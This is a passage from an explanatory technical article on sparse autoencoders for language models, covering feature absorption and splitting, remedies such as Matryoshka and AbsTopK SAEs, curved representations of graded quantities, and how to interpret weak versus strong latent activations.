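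Karvonen and colleagues ran the tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, absorption generally fell as more latents were allowed to fire. It increased with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had the most absorption. Gated SAEs, which largely correct the average shrinkage, reconstructed the model's vectors better than SAEs trained with p-annealing but consistently had more absorption. An SAE's values can therefore be accurate on average even when many of them are wrongly zero.

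### When absorption is the cheaper code

If the general feature's intensity varies, full absorption lowers the sparsity penalty but adds reconstruction error. We can calculate the break-even point for an SAE with an L0 penalty of λ per active latent, although this is not a published result. On inputs with both features, two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ and leave no error. One merged latent incurs a penalty of λ, but if the specific feature's intensity is constant, it adds the same amount of the general feature every time. The best constant amount is the average, which leaves a mean squared error equal to the variance of the general feature's intensity on those inputs. The two options therefore break even when that variance equals λ.

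Full absorption therefore gives a lower loss than separate latents when that variance is below λ. With λ = 0.25, the threat latent would fully absorb anger if the standard deviation of anger among threats were below 0.5. Concepts that vary a lot within each specific context are less prone to full absorption. Partial absorption can still give a lower loss than either option, because the general latent then needs to fire only when the merged latent contributes much too little.

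Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a break-even point for something else they call absorption, in which one general latent replaces several specific ones. In their model, "fruit" has a direction v of length one, and each kind of fruit has the direction v + αr. The r for each fruit has length one and is perpendicular to v and to the r of every other fruit. If k fruits are active with an intensity of 1 each, an SAE can use

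- k fruit-specific latents, at a cost of kλ and with no error; or
- one general fruit latent, at a cost of λ and with a squared error of α²k.

The general latent gives a lower loss than the specific latents when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1), a threshold they call a phase boundary. With α = 0.5 and three active fruits, the boundary is 0.375. At λ = 0.5, the loss is 1.5 with the specific latents and 1.25 with the general latent (a penalty of 0.5 plus an error of 0.75).

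When only one fruit is active, the specific latent always activates instead of the general one, because it adds the same penalty λ and leaves no error. The word "short" is such a case, since only one specific word is present. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not predict latents that fail to activate on some examples of their own concept, as happened in the first-letter study.

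In their model, the general latent's value above the boundary is the sum of the fruits' intensities, so three fruits with an intensity of 1 and one fruit with an intensity of 3 both give it a value of 3. A reader can't tell from the value whether there are more instances of a concept or a stronger instance. In an experiment on Pythia-160m, they combined recorded activation vectors for one to four members of a category and passed the result through an SAE. Activation along the category's direction rose with the number of members, with a rank correlation of 0.96 at layer 6.

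The evidence for the boundary is mixed. In 30 synthetic settings, the switch between codes came within 6% of the prediction, but this test mostly checks the arithmetic because it compares the same two losses as the theorem. TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

For Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues preregistered the prediction that categories with a higher boundary would be less likely to have the same strongest latent for most of their members, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The correlation was +0.41, and close to zero after they controlled for category size. They then developed another measure, which compares how well the decoder columns match a category's general direction with how well they match its members' directions. They fixed this measure before testing it on new categories, where it gave correlations of −0.61 at layer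 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, both in the predicted direction.

Testing new categories makes it less likely that the second result is due to chance. But the researchers chose the measure after the first one failed, and they calculated the general direction differently in the two layers. Also, because the measure concerns decoder columns, the result doesn't show that the boundary predicts errors in activation values.

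### Matryoshka SAEs

The remedy with the best evidence is the Matryoshka SAE. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents, using five nested sets that must each reconstruct the model's vector on their own. The smallest set contains the first 2,048 latents, the next contains the first 6,144, and the largest contains them all. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" is not, the "starts with S" latent has to fire on "short" for the smallest set to reconstruct that word well.

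They compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 72% | 70% |

Training the Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer. Its loss in reconstruction is small for a tenfold reduction in absorption. However, Karvonen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Matryoshka SAE, found that it was often no better than other designs across their tests when more than 200 latents were active.

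Nesting doesn't prevent absorption between two latents that first appear at the same level, because every nested SAE that contains one of them also contains the other. It could also make hedging worse. An SAE with 2,048 latents is in the size range where hedging was most common in Gemma-2-2B, so its general latents might avoid absorption but take on parts of other features. First letters and the features in Bussmann and colleagues' toy model are either present or absent, so tests on them don't show whether the values of Matryoshka latents track intensity more accurately.

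*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) transfers a core set of encoder directions from one Matryoshka SAE to the next. The resulting SAEs had as little absorption as ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, or less, but the scores for how well a language model could explain their latents fell sharply when few latents were active.

### Tied encoders and subspace latents

Absorption requires an encoder row that differs from its decoder column, such as a row of s − t for a column of s. Tying the encoder to the decoder prevents absorption by making each row equal its column. In toy experiments with four perpendicular features, tied SAEs recovered every feature, while untied SAEs showed absorption. With ten features in nine dimensions, tied SAEs still recovered the feature directions but no longer reconstructed the inputs exactly. These experiments didn't include a language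 model.

Tying the encoder to the decoder would avoid false zeros from absorption, but it has a serious drawback for anyone who wants to read intensities. The encoder could no longer adjust its rows to avoid interference, as it did in the cat and happy example, so a feature's value would be too high whenever overlapping features were active. The accurate encoder row for cat in that example also differed from its decoder column, so a mismatch between the two does not prove absorption.

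In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) replace single latents with groups that each have several decoder directions. The sparsity limit applies to the number of active groups, so merging two directions in the same group doesn't reduce that number. They report less absorption than with standard SAEs on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but less accurate reconstruction on GPT-2.

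A group has several values on each input, so its user has to combine them into one intensity. The obvious choice, the length of the vector that the group adds to the reconstruction, can mix the intensities of different features. If a group contained both "starts with S" and "short", this length would be 1 for most S words and 1.41 for "short", even though the intensity of "starts with S" was the same. To measure "starts with S" alone, the user would need to know its direction within the group.

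### Adding up the contributions

Absorption moves a feature's intensity to other latents but doesn't necessarily lose it. One could therefore try to recover it by adding up every latent's contribution along the concept's direction, p:

Σ fᵢ (dᵢ · p)

For the furious legal threat, the anger latent contributes 0.5. The threat latent has a value of 1.41 and a cosine of 0.71 with anger, so it contributes 1.0. The total is 1.5, which is correct. For the mild threat, the anger latent contributes 0 and the threat latent contributes 1.0. The total of 1.0 is closer to the true 0.8 than the anger latent's value alone. In the toy model with partial absorption, the same calculation gives 1.00, 0.90 and 0.78 for true intensities of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.75.

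The sum is the length of the SAE's reconstruction along p, excluding the offset b_dec. It is therefore as accurate as the reconstruction in that direction, however the latents divide the feature. Any anger the SAE fails to reconstruct will also be missing from the sum.

Even with a perfect reconstruction, the sum gives the right intensity only if the other active features are perpendicular to p. In the cat and happy example, the happy latent had the correct value of 1.0. Summing along the happy direction adds 2.0 × 0.6 from the cat latent and gives 2.2, which restores the interference the encoder had removed.

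It is hard to tell which latents have absorbed the concept and should be included. In the first-letter study, most absorbing latents had a cosine of about 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, and the cut-off was 0.025. Gemma-2-2B's vectors have 2,304 entries, and two random vectors with that many entries typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. A small positive cosine could therefore mean that a latent has absorbed part of the concept, or only that two unrelated features overlap.

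The method also needs a good direction to sum along. A trained probe can provide one, but training it requires examples labelled for the concept. The general latent's decoder column needs no labels, but it may be wrong if the latent has mixed in other features.

If we had a reliable direction for a concept, we could measure the model's own vector along it and avoid the SAE's reconstruction error. The first-letter probes work this way, and they detected letters better than the SAE latents did. We can still use the SAE to see which latents contribute to the total along that direction, but that total is not the activation value of the latent labelled "anger".

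## One graded concept spread over several latents

A latent can also miss its concept because the SAE has divided the concept among several latents. Researchers call this feature splitting, and they usually notice it when comparing SAEs of different sizes. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The one with about 1 million latents had a single latent for San Francisco, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. The new latents pointed in similar directions to the old one, but each covered something more specific. (In absorption, by contrast, the general latent survives with gaps.)

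A passage can therefore be entirely about San Francisco and still have a value of zero on most of the eleven latents. The highest value among them, or their sum, would better indicate how much the text is about the city.

This is splitting by topic, and each narrow latent might still track intensity within its own topic. Splitting by intensity would make activation values harder to interpret, because one latent might fire on mild anger and another on rage. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE is likely to have a latent for a concept once the concept appears in about one in N tokens, where N is the number of latents that ever fire. A large enough SAE should therefore have a latent for rage if it represents rage as a separate concept, which depends on how the model represents rising anger.

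### When strength only lengthens the vector

Suppose that anger has a single direction and stronger anger gives a longer vector along it. One latent can then represent every level of anger without error. A second latent with the same direction could take over above an intensity of, say, 5, but the loss would stay the same because there would still be only one active latent, with the same value.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reaches a similar conclusion for extremely wide SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. As the SAE widens, it divides the data more finely until every ray (all positive multiples of one direction) has its own latent. Weak and strong anger along the same direction therefore share a latent. The result assumes the best possible activation values for each input and about n²/2 latents for n training vectors, which no real SAE has.

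### When strength also turns the vector

Suppose the vector keeps a length of 1 but turns as anger rises, from 0 degrees for mild irritation to 90 degrees for fury, and an SAE has three latents with decoder columns at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The exact reconstruction with the smallest L1 penalty uses the one or two latents nearest to the vector. For an angle φ between 0 and 45 degrees, the first latent has the value sin(45° − φ)/sin 45° and the second has sin φ/sin 45°. The same pattern repeats between 45 and 90 degrees with the second and third latents.

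| Angle | 0° latent | 45° latent | 90° latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 45° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 67.5° | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The middle latent rises and then falls as anger increases. If someone had labelled it "anger", the most furious email would get a value of zero, and 0.54 could mean either fairly mild or fairly strong anger. The 0° latent falls as anger increases. Only the 90° latent never falls, but it has the same value at every level in the lower half.

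A real encoder can match the outer two columns exactly, with rows of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but can only approximate the middle one. A row along 45 degrees, with a bias that cancels its output at both ends, gives 0.74 at 22.5 degrees instead of 0.54. This latent is also very sensitive to the vector's length, and its value at 45 degrees would drop from 1 to 0.32 if the vector there were 20% shorter.

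Two latents, at 0 and 90 degrees, could reconstruct every vector in the example. The value of the 90° latent would then rise at every step, from 0 to 0.38, 0.71, 0.92 and 1. But at 45 degrees both latents would have a value of 0.71, for an L1 of 1.41, whereas the middle latent alone could reconstruct the vector with a value of 1. Dalili and Mahdavi proved more generally that when a feature fills a space of two or more dimensions, adding an in-between direction lowers the L1 loss even if the existing latents already span the space. Their proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

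A tight limit on the number of active latents also causes splitting. If only one latent can be active for this feature, it has to point almost exactly along the vector. Covering the quarter turn takes 8 latents for an error of at most 10%, 16 for 5%, and 79 for 1%. Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem gives similar growth for a two-dimensional feature, where the number of latents rises at least in proportion to one over the error. The number rises faster with more dimensions and the same limit.

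If the vectors move along a straight line as the quantity increases, a latent's pre-activation changes at a constant rate, so a ReLU or JumpReLU latent can't be off at both ends and on in the middle. If one is, the vectors must follow a curve, or something else in them must change along with the quantity. A TopK latent could also turn off because stronger latents displace it.

When a concept is split over several latents, combining them can still recover the order of the texts. In the table, the 90° value minus the 0° value rises from −1 to −0.54, 0, 0.54 and 1.

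### Quantities with two poles

Some quantities, such as sentiment, run in two directions from a neutral point. Suppose the model represents sentiment along one line, with −3 for a scathing review, 0 for a neutral one and 3 for a glowing one. A latent that points towards the positive end outputs 3 for the glowing review and zero for the other two, so its value doesn't distinguish a neutral review from a scathing one. The SAE needs a second latent pointing the other way, and the reader needs both values to tell where a review falls on the line.

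One latent could cover the whole line if the SAE's offset were at the negative end. Its values would then run from 0 to 6, with 3 for a neutral review. But if most reviews are neutral, this adds an L1 penalty to nearly every input. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* finds that, for data that varies along a single line, the best code has one latent if the data is sparse and two opposed latents if it is dense.

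Trained SAEs contain pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and in a public JumpReLU SAE. Many of them formed such pairs, and each pair reconstructed the model's vectors along a single line. The number of these frequent latents stabilized early in training, which the paper takes as a sign that they reflect real structure in the model. The pairing doesn't establish what quantity, if any, varies along each line.

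### Allowing negative values

In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) propose letting a latent take negative values. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations, while AbsTopK keeps the k furthest from zero and leaves their signs unchanged. With pre-activations of 5, −4, 3 and −1 and k = 2, TopK keeps 5 and 3, and AbsTopK keeps 5 and −4. A single sentiment latent could then be −3 for the scathing review and 3 for the glowing one.

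They trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four models, the largest being Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error than the other two at most sparsity levels, and scored higher on a set of seven probing and steering tasks. They then used latents to steer models towards safer behaviour, and measured the effect with HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Higher scores are better on both. They compared the SAEs with difference-in-means, which needs labelled examples and subtracts the average vector of texts without a concept from the average vector of texts with it.

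| Method | Qwen3-4B, layer 18: HarmBench | MMLU | Gemma2-2B, layer 12: HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.0 | 77.3 | 19.0 | 52.2 |
| JumpReLU | 79.1 | 75.0 | 69.5 | 48.8 |
| TopK | 78.2 | 75.2 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| AbsTopK | 81.3 | 75.9 | 70.2 | 51.3 |
| Difference-in-means | 80.6 | 75.8 | 70.8 | 51.0 |

AbsTopK beat both other SAEs on both tests, in this layer and two others, by 0.4 to 2.5 points. Part of its reconstruction advantage may come from greater capacity, since each AbsTopK latent can write in two opposite directions and an ordinary latent in only one. A comparison with TopK SAEs twice as wide would help show how much of the advantage comes from capacity.

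The evidence on how to read these values comes from a single latent, which was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. This shows that the sign can separate two opposites, but doesn't test whether a value of −4 means more than −2. Zhu and colleagues treat opposite signs as opposite meanings, but the training doesn't guarantee that they are. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues stored unrelated features in opposite directions to save space. AbsTopK could put such a pair on one latent, and a negative value would then indicate an unrelated concept rather than the opposite one.

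### Latents for character counts

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of latents dividing up a quantity in a large language model. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains.

"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" broke ordinary prose into lines, with widths of 15, 20 and so on up to 150 characters. Using a crosscoder with 10 million latents, it then averaged each latent's value at each count of characters so far in the line. Ten latents had smooth curves that changed a lot with the count. One fired at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts, and two of the ten latents were active at most of the counts.

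This is the pattern in the three-latent table, with a longer curve. The model's average vectors for the 150 counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Adding up the contributions of the ten latents reproduces this curve closely, with slight kinks. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's position on the curve with that of another count, the model broke lines of text in different places, so it uses the curve.

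A high value on the 35-to-55 latent means that the count is near the middle of that band. A low value could mean that the count is near either edge, and you can tell which from the values of the neighbouring latents. Gurnee and colleagues also interpret the length of the vector within these six dimensions as the model's confidence in its count. If so, a latent's value depends on both how close the count is to the latent's band and how confident the model is.

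A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), but a good linear prediction doesn't show that any single latent rises with the quantity. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single dimension would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart, while a separate dimension for each count would use too many dimensions. They see a curve in a few dimensions as a compromise.

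### Years, days and months

Curved representations are not limited to counting. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found them in Llama3.1-8B for age, temperature, colour and days of the week. They call these shapes manifolds, meaning curved, low-dimensional structures, and distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the curve, and their values together give the position, as with only the 0° and 90° latents.
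- Shattering: different latents cover different stretches, with almost no overlap.
- Dilution: many overlapping latents are active at once, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

They first tested this on synthetic 128-dimensional vectors, each built by adding together a few of 48 known shapes, such as circles, helices and line segments. TopK SAEs with 512 latents shattered the shapes when k, the number of latents that can be active at once, was very low. The SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes at around k = 4 and diluted them at higher values.

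For Llama3.1-8B, they trained SAEs of five types (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on 500 million tokens, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then chose latents one at a time to reconstruct each curve. The reconstruction kept improving well past the number of latents that would have sufficed for capture, so they conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. This result is an average over SAE types and concepts, so individual concepts could be less diluted.

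Their plots of the ten strongest latents against the year show that some carry information about the decade, while others respond to the last digit and peak every ten years. One of these might be high for 1973, 1983 and 1993 and low in between. A researcher who tested it only on texts from 1970 to 1973 would see it rise steadily with time.

Dalili and Mahdavi found similar scatter for the months, which Mistral-7B represents in a ring. Of the 77 latents they selected for responding to month names, the 12 that contributed most accounted for only 28% of the total activation on those words. In their own SAE, which groups directions together, 2 of the 8 selected groups accounted for 67%, and the average positions within the leading group formed a complete ring in calendar order. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first adds up single values and the second adds up the lengths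 of group vectors. A ring also has no "more" or "less", so a reader would need the position within the group and couldn't use the length of its vector.

### Counters in formal languages

Artificial languages let researchers check activation values against an exact count. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small two-block transformers on such languages, then trained SAEs on the first block's output.

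One language, called Expr, consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first. To detect when an expression is complete, the model has to track how many sub-expressions are still missing. In "+ × 2 3 4", this count is 2 after the plus sign, 3 after the multiplication sign, and 2, 1 and 0 after the three digits. One latent fired only when the count was 1, which here is after the "3". Its values correlated with this description at 0.972. A zero on this latent could mean that the expression is finished or that it needs five more sub-expressions.

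The second language consists of matched brackets of two types, and the graded quantity is depth, the number of brackets still open. One latent fired at depths of 11 or more, in a model where the average depth was 8.3. Its activation values had a correlation of 0.924 with a yes-or-no description, which doesn't show whether the values rise between depths of 11 and 20.

Another type of latent did vary with depth, but less directly. Its values fell into a few narrow ranges, and the value at an opening bracket, together with the depth, determined the value at the matching closing bracket. Someone who knew both values could work out the depth, so the latent's value carried information about depth but was not a measure of it.

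Menon and colleagues found these latents by inspecting them one by one and guessing what each one represented. The interpretable ones came mostly from TopK SAEs, and results depended heavily on training settings. Setting the Expr latent to a high or low value did not change how many expressions the model generated, so the latent may only reflect a count stored elsewhere in the model.

### How much direct evidence there is

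There is little direct evidence that SAEs for language models split concepts by intensity. The two best examples are character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and years in Llama3.1-8B, and the first comes from a crosscoder, not a standard SAE. Counts and years are positions on a scale, so 1990 isn't a stronger instance of anything than 1980 in the way that rage is stronger than irritation. None of these studies plots latents against ratings of how angry or polite a text is.

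Bhalla and colleagues come closest to showing one graded concept spread over several latents. Using a search without labels, they found a group of latents in Llama3.1-8B that they interpret as representing the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. They arrived at this interpretation by inspecting the group after finding it, so it still needs to be tested on texts with known levels of uncertainty.

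As anger gets stronger, its vector might change direction, as the vector for character count does, or it might only get longer. By the geometric argument, anger would be split over several latents only if the direction changes. There is too little evidence to guess how often that happens for emotions and attitudes.

### How to look for it

Gurnee and colleagues' procedure would work for any graded quantity that researchers can label. They would collect texts that cover the whole range, average every latent's value at each level, and plot the latents whose averages change most. A curve that rises throughout supports using the latent's value to rank texts by that quantity. A hump means the latent responds to a band of levels, and a step means it detects a threshold.

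It is important to plot all the latents, even those whose labels seem unrelated, because choosing them by the similarity of their decoder columns could miss part of the family. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents, using the three main latents for each of colours, days and temperature. Neither similarity between decoder columns nor correlation between activation values recovered the groups. Measures based on which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked best. Latents for neighbouring bands can point in quite different directions, and latents for distant bands almost never fire on the same text.

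Correlation with the quantity is also a poor way to find these latents. The 45° latent's values in the table (0, 0.54, 1, 0.54 and 0) have a correlation of exactly zero with the angle, so a search for latents that correlate with anger would discard it. A search limited to mild and moderate texts would wrongly accept it as a measure of anger across the whole range, because the latent rises with every step from mild to moderate.

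A latent's average activation across the texts at a given level can rise because the latent fires on more of them or because it fires more strongly on the same share of them. Plotting the share of texts on which the latent is active separately from its average value when active would show which is happening.

A concept can also appear to be split by intensity when the latents are responding to other features that vary with it. Furious emails contain more swearing, capital letters and legal threats than irritated ones, so a latent that fires only on the angriest emails may be responding to the swearing. Bhalla and colleagues reduced this problem by using template sentences in which little changes except the quantity. For anger, one could write the same complaint at several levels of anger, with and without swearing, and check whether the latent's activation follows the same curve across those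 levels.

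## What low and high values of the same latent respond to

Most studies of a latent's range start with a value, collect texts that produce it, and check whether the concept is there. This shows how reliably a high or low value indicates the concept, but not whether the value rises with the concept's strength. To test that for anger, one would start with texts at known levels of anger and measure the latent's value on each.

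### The Arabic-script latent

Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer language model examined a latent that fires on text in Arabic script. A program can recognise the script from its characters, so the researchers could score every token by

log( P(token | Arabic script) / P(token) )

The score is positive if the token is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. The scores were then compared with the latent's values.

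Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share was 25% when the latent was barely active and 98% when its value was above 5. Even a very weak activation was therefore good evidence of Arabic script, which was almost 200 times as likely there as on a random token.

Over 40 million tokens, the Arabic latent's values had a correlation of 0.74 with the score, which was cut off at zero. In the same test, the correlation was 0.55 for a Hebrew latent and 0.38 for one that fires on base64, a way of writing computer data as text. The researchers attributed the low base64 correlation mainly to their score, which also counted strings that had a separate latent. Very few of the tokens contain Arabic, Hebrew or base64, so these correlations depend heavily on whether the latent is on or off.

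The Arabic results support treating an activation value as evidence that the concept is present, and a higher value as stronger evidence. They can't show whether the value measures how strongly the concept is present, because one Arabic letter is not more Arabic than another.

### Scoring specificity in Claude 3 Sonnet

No simple program can recognise a discussion of neuroscience. Templeton and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, judge the texts. They chose four latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure, and collected about 1,000 activations of each. Opus graded each one on the scale from 0 to 3 mentioned earlier:

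- 3: the label cleanly identifies the text that activates the latent.
- 2: the label is loosely related to that text, or fits something close by.
- 1: the label is only vaguely related, or fits something further away.
- 0: the label is irrelevant to the whole passage.

Opus rated texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the labels, and the fit got worse as activations weakened. The bridge latent fired weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, and the transit latent fired weakly on assembly instructions about which holes to put parts through.

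The researchers picked the four latents for their simple labels, so the sample isn't representative. The scale also stops at 3, and a passing mention of the bridge and a long description of it can both get that score, so we can't tell from the scores whether the description produces a higher activation value.

Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about the weak activations, partly because the largest ones affect the model most. They had also seen that rounding weak values down to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. But rounding also removes real, mild instances of the concept, and a specificity score doesn't measure that loss.

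### Most activations are weak

A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, draws a much less favourable conclusion from the same graph. It estimates by eye that the bridge label fits fewer than 10% of the latent's activations, and that the text behind the median activation is unrelated to the bridge. This is a rough estimate for one latent. The label could still score very well on the strongest activations, because a latent can have many more weak activations than strong ones.

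Here is an invented latent that fires 1,000 times:

| Activation value | Times active | Share about the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 800 | 20% |
| 2–4 | 120 | 50% |
| 4–6 | 50 | 80% |
| 6–8 | 20 | 100% |
| 8–10 | 10 | 100% |

The 20 strongest examples are all about the bridge. Averaging the five rows gives 70%. Counting every activation equally gives 29%, because most of them are in the first row. Weighting each activation by its value, taken as the midpoint of its range, gives about 47%.

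The relevant figure depends on how you use the latent. The 47% is the share of the latent's total contribution to the reconstruction that comes from its labelled concept. Anthropic's 2023 study used a similar weighting and found that most of the Arabic latent's total came from Arabic text.

The 29% is the relevant figure for an alarm that goes off whenever the latent fires. The forum post gives the example of shutting down an AI when its "code error" latent fires too much, and says that a higher threshold would prevent some false alarms but miss some real errors. In the table, an alarm with a threshold of 4 is right 70 times out of 80 but catches only 70 of the 290 activations about the bridge.

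### Labels made from the top examples

Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, which come from the bottom rows of a table like this one. If they also test the label on strong activations, it will pass even if it is wrong about most of the texts that activate the latent.

One remedy is to sample by decile, which means sorting the latent's active values and dividing them into ten groups of equal size. In the invented example, the lowest eight deciles all fall between 0 and 2, while every value above 4 is in the top decile. Sampling by decile therefore gives a representative view of what the latent usually responds to, but it puts most of the scale into one group. Ranges of equal width, as in the table, are better for showing how the response changes along the scale.

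*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) compared labels made in different ways for more than 500 latents. A language model wrote each label after seeing 40 short excerpts that activated the latent. The excerpts came from the top of the latent's activation range, from random activations, or in equal numbers from different parts of the range. A language model then used the label to judge 200 other excerpts, 100 that activated the latent (ten from each decile) and 100 that did not.

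Labels made from the top examples were more specific than labels made from the whole range, and better at ruling out excerpts that didn't activate the latent. But they were less accurate overall and did especially badly in the low deciles. Labels made from the whole range also became less accurate there, though the drop was smaller.

The researchers give two cases with opposite results. The scores below are for "detection", in which the model judges whole excerpts and guessing would score 0.5.

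| Latent | Label from top examples | Score | Label from the whole range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Things that separate or protect | 0.74 | Buffers and cushions, but also "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.93 |
| Food | Descriptions of food and eating | 0.89 | Words near prepositions and articles | 0.54 |

The top examples for the first latent didn't show that it also responds to similar-looking words, such as "Buffy". An activation on "Buffy" doesn't indicate a small amount of buffering. For the second latent, giving the labelling model the wider sample made its label almost useless. Sampling by decile therefore improves the testing of labels more reliably than it improves the labels themselves.

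Paulo and colleagues also hid the activation values from the labelling model, so that it saw only which tokens were active. The median detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.73. The values could still be informative, because the test measures only how well a label predicts whether a latent is active, not how strongly. Even a label that was right in every decile might not explain why the latent has a value of 2 on one text and 8 on another.

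### Four explanations of a weak activation

Suppose an anger latent often reaches 6 but has a value of 1 on a particular letter. The low value has at least four possible explanations, and each predicts a different result if we edit the letter.

| Explanation | What the letter is like | Edit that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker instance | Mildly angry | Make it angrier on the same topic, and the value rises steadily |
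| A related concept | Sad or disappointed, but not angry | Make it sadder but no angrier, and the latent keeps firing |
| Interference | Not angry, but about a court case | Change the topic and nothing else, and the value disappears |
| Uncertainty | Hard to tell if it is angry | Settle the question earlier in the letter, and the value jumps up or falls to zero |

Templeton and colleagues suggest versions of the last three for the weak activations in Claude 3 Sonnet. They add that the SAE may have separated the features badly, or that the label may be slightly wrong. Their list doesn't include weaker instances of the concept, perhaps because they were studying latents for concepts such as a bridge, which has no obvious degrees.

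If a related concept causes a latent's low values, people should be able to name what the weakly activating texts have in common. The bridge latent, for example, activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Plotting the anger latent's values separately for angry, sad and excited letters would show whether sadness or excitement produces the low values. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses distributions of activations for different concepts to compare SAEs with the models they were trained on.

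Interference can be partly calculated. If the "court" latent has a value of 10, and its decoder column has a dot product of 0.1 with the anger latent's encoder row, it adds 1 to the anger latent's pre-activation, which could account for the whole activation. The "sadness" latent might also add 1, but because the model represents sadness and anger with similar directions. The calculation identifies the source of the value, but a person still has to judge whether the overlap reflects related concepts or is interference.

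Comparing separately trained models can also help, since they should have different accidental overlaps. Anthropic's 2023 study trained a second one-layer model from a different random starting point and found a matching Arabic latent. The two latents' values had a correlation of 0.91, but the second latent was more specific to Arabic at values between 0 and 1. This suggests that at least some of the first latent's weakest activations were accidents of training.

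These explanations can all be true of the same latent. Some of its weak activations may be responses to mild anger and others may come from interference, in which case we can learn little about the rest by editing one letter.

### Degree and confidence

Uncertainty is the hardest of the four to tell apart from degree, because in both cases the latent is responding to the right concept. Compare two letters to a shop:

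- "I'm a little annoyed that the parcel came two days late."
- "Well, that was quick."

The first writer is certainly angry, but only mildly. The second may be pleased, or may be furious and sarcastic. Say that mild anger has a degree of 2 and fury a degree of 4, and that the model gives the second writer a 50% chance of being furious and otherwise not angry at all. A latent might then represent any of these quantities:

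| Quantity | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, if the writer is angry | 2 | 4 |
| Probability that the writer is angry | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability times degree | 2 | 2 |

The second letter scores higher on the first quantity, lower on the second, and the same on the third. Many such pairs would show which quantity the latent is closest to. A study that used only unambiguous letters could not distinguish the first quantity from the third, because they are equal whenever the probability is 1.

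Another test is to add a sentence before each letter. A latent that depends on probability should rise on the second letter if the added sentence is "I have been waiting for six weeks", and fall to zero if it is "I only ordered this morning!" The first letter's value should hardly change after a sentence that only confirms the writer is slightly annoyed. The added sentence has to come first because, in the usual left-to-right language model, later words can't change the vectors for earlier ones.

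The model's confidence is also different from the reader's. The share of Arabic text rose from 25% to 98% with the latent's value, so a reader can be more confident that text is Arabic when the value is high. That would be true even if the model was never in doubt and all the errors came from interference, which produces many small values and few large ones. We would therefore expect specificity to rise with the value whether the latent tracks degree, tracks confidence, or is a simple on-or-off detector with noise.

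### Comparisons with graded material

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used a more direct method: they chose texts first and then recorded the values. They studied a latent in Llama 3.1 8B labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". They wrote 16 sentences, four for each level of the scale that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 Sonnet. Sentences at the lowest level were about subjects such as quantum physics. Those at the next level described cafés and morning drinks, those at the third mentioned a latte or a macchiato in passing, and those at the highest described coffee in detail.

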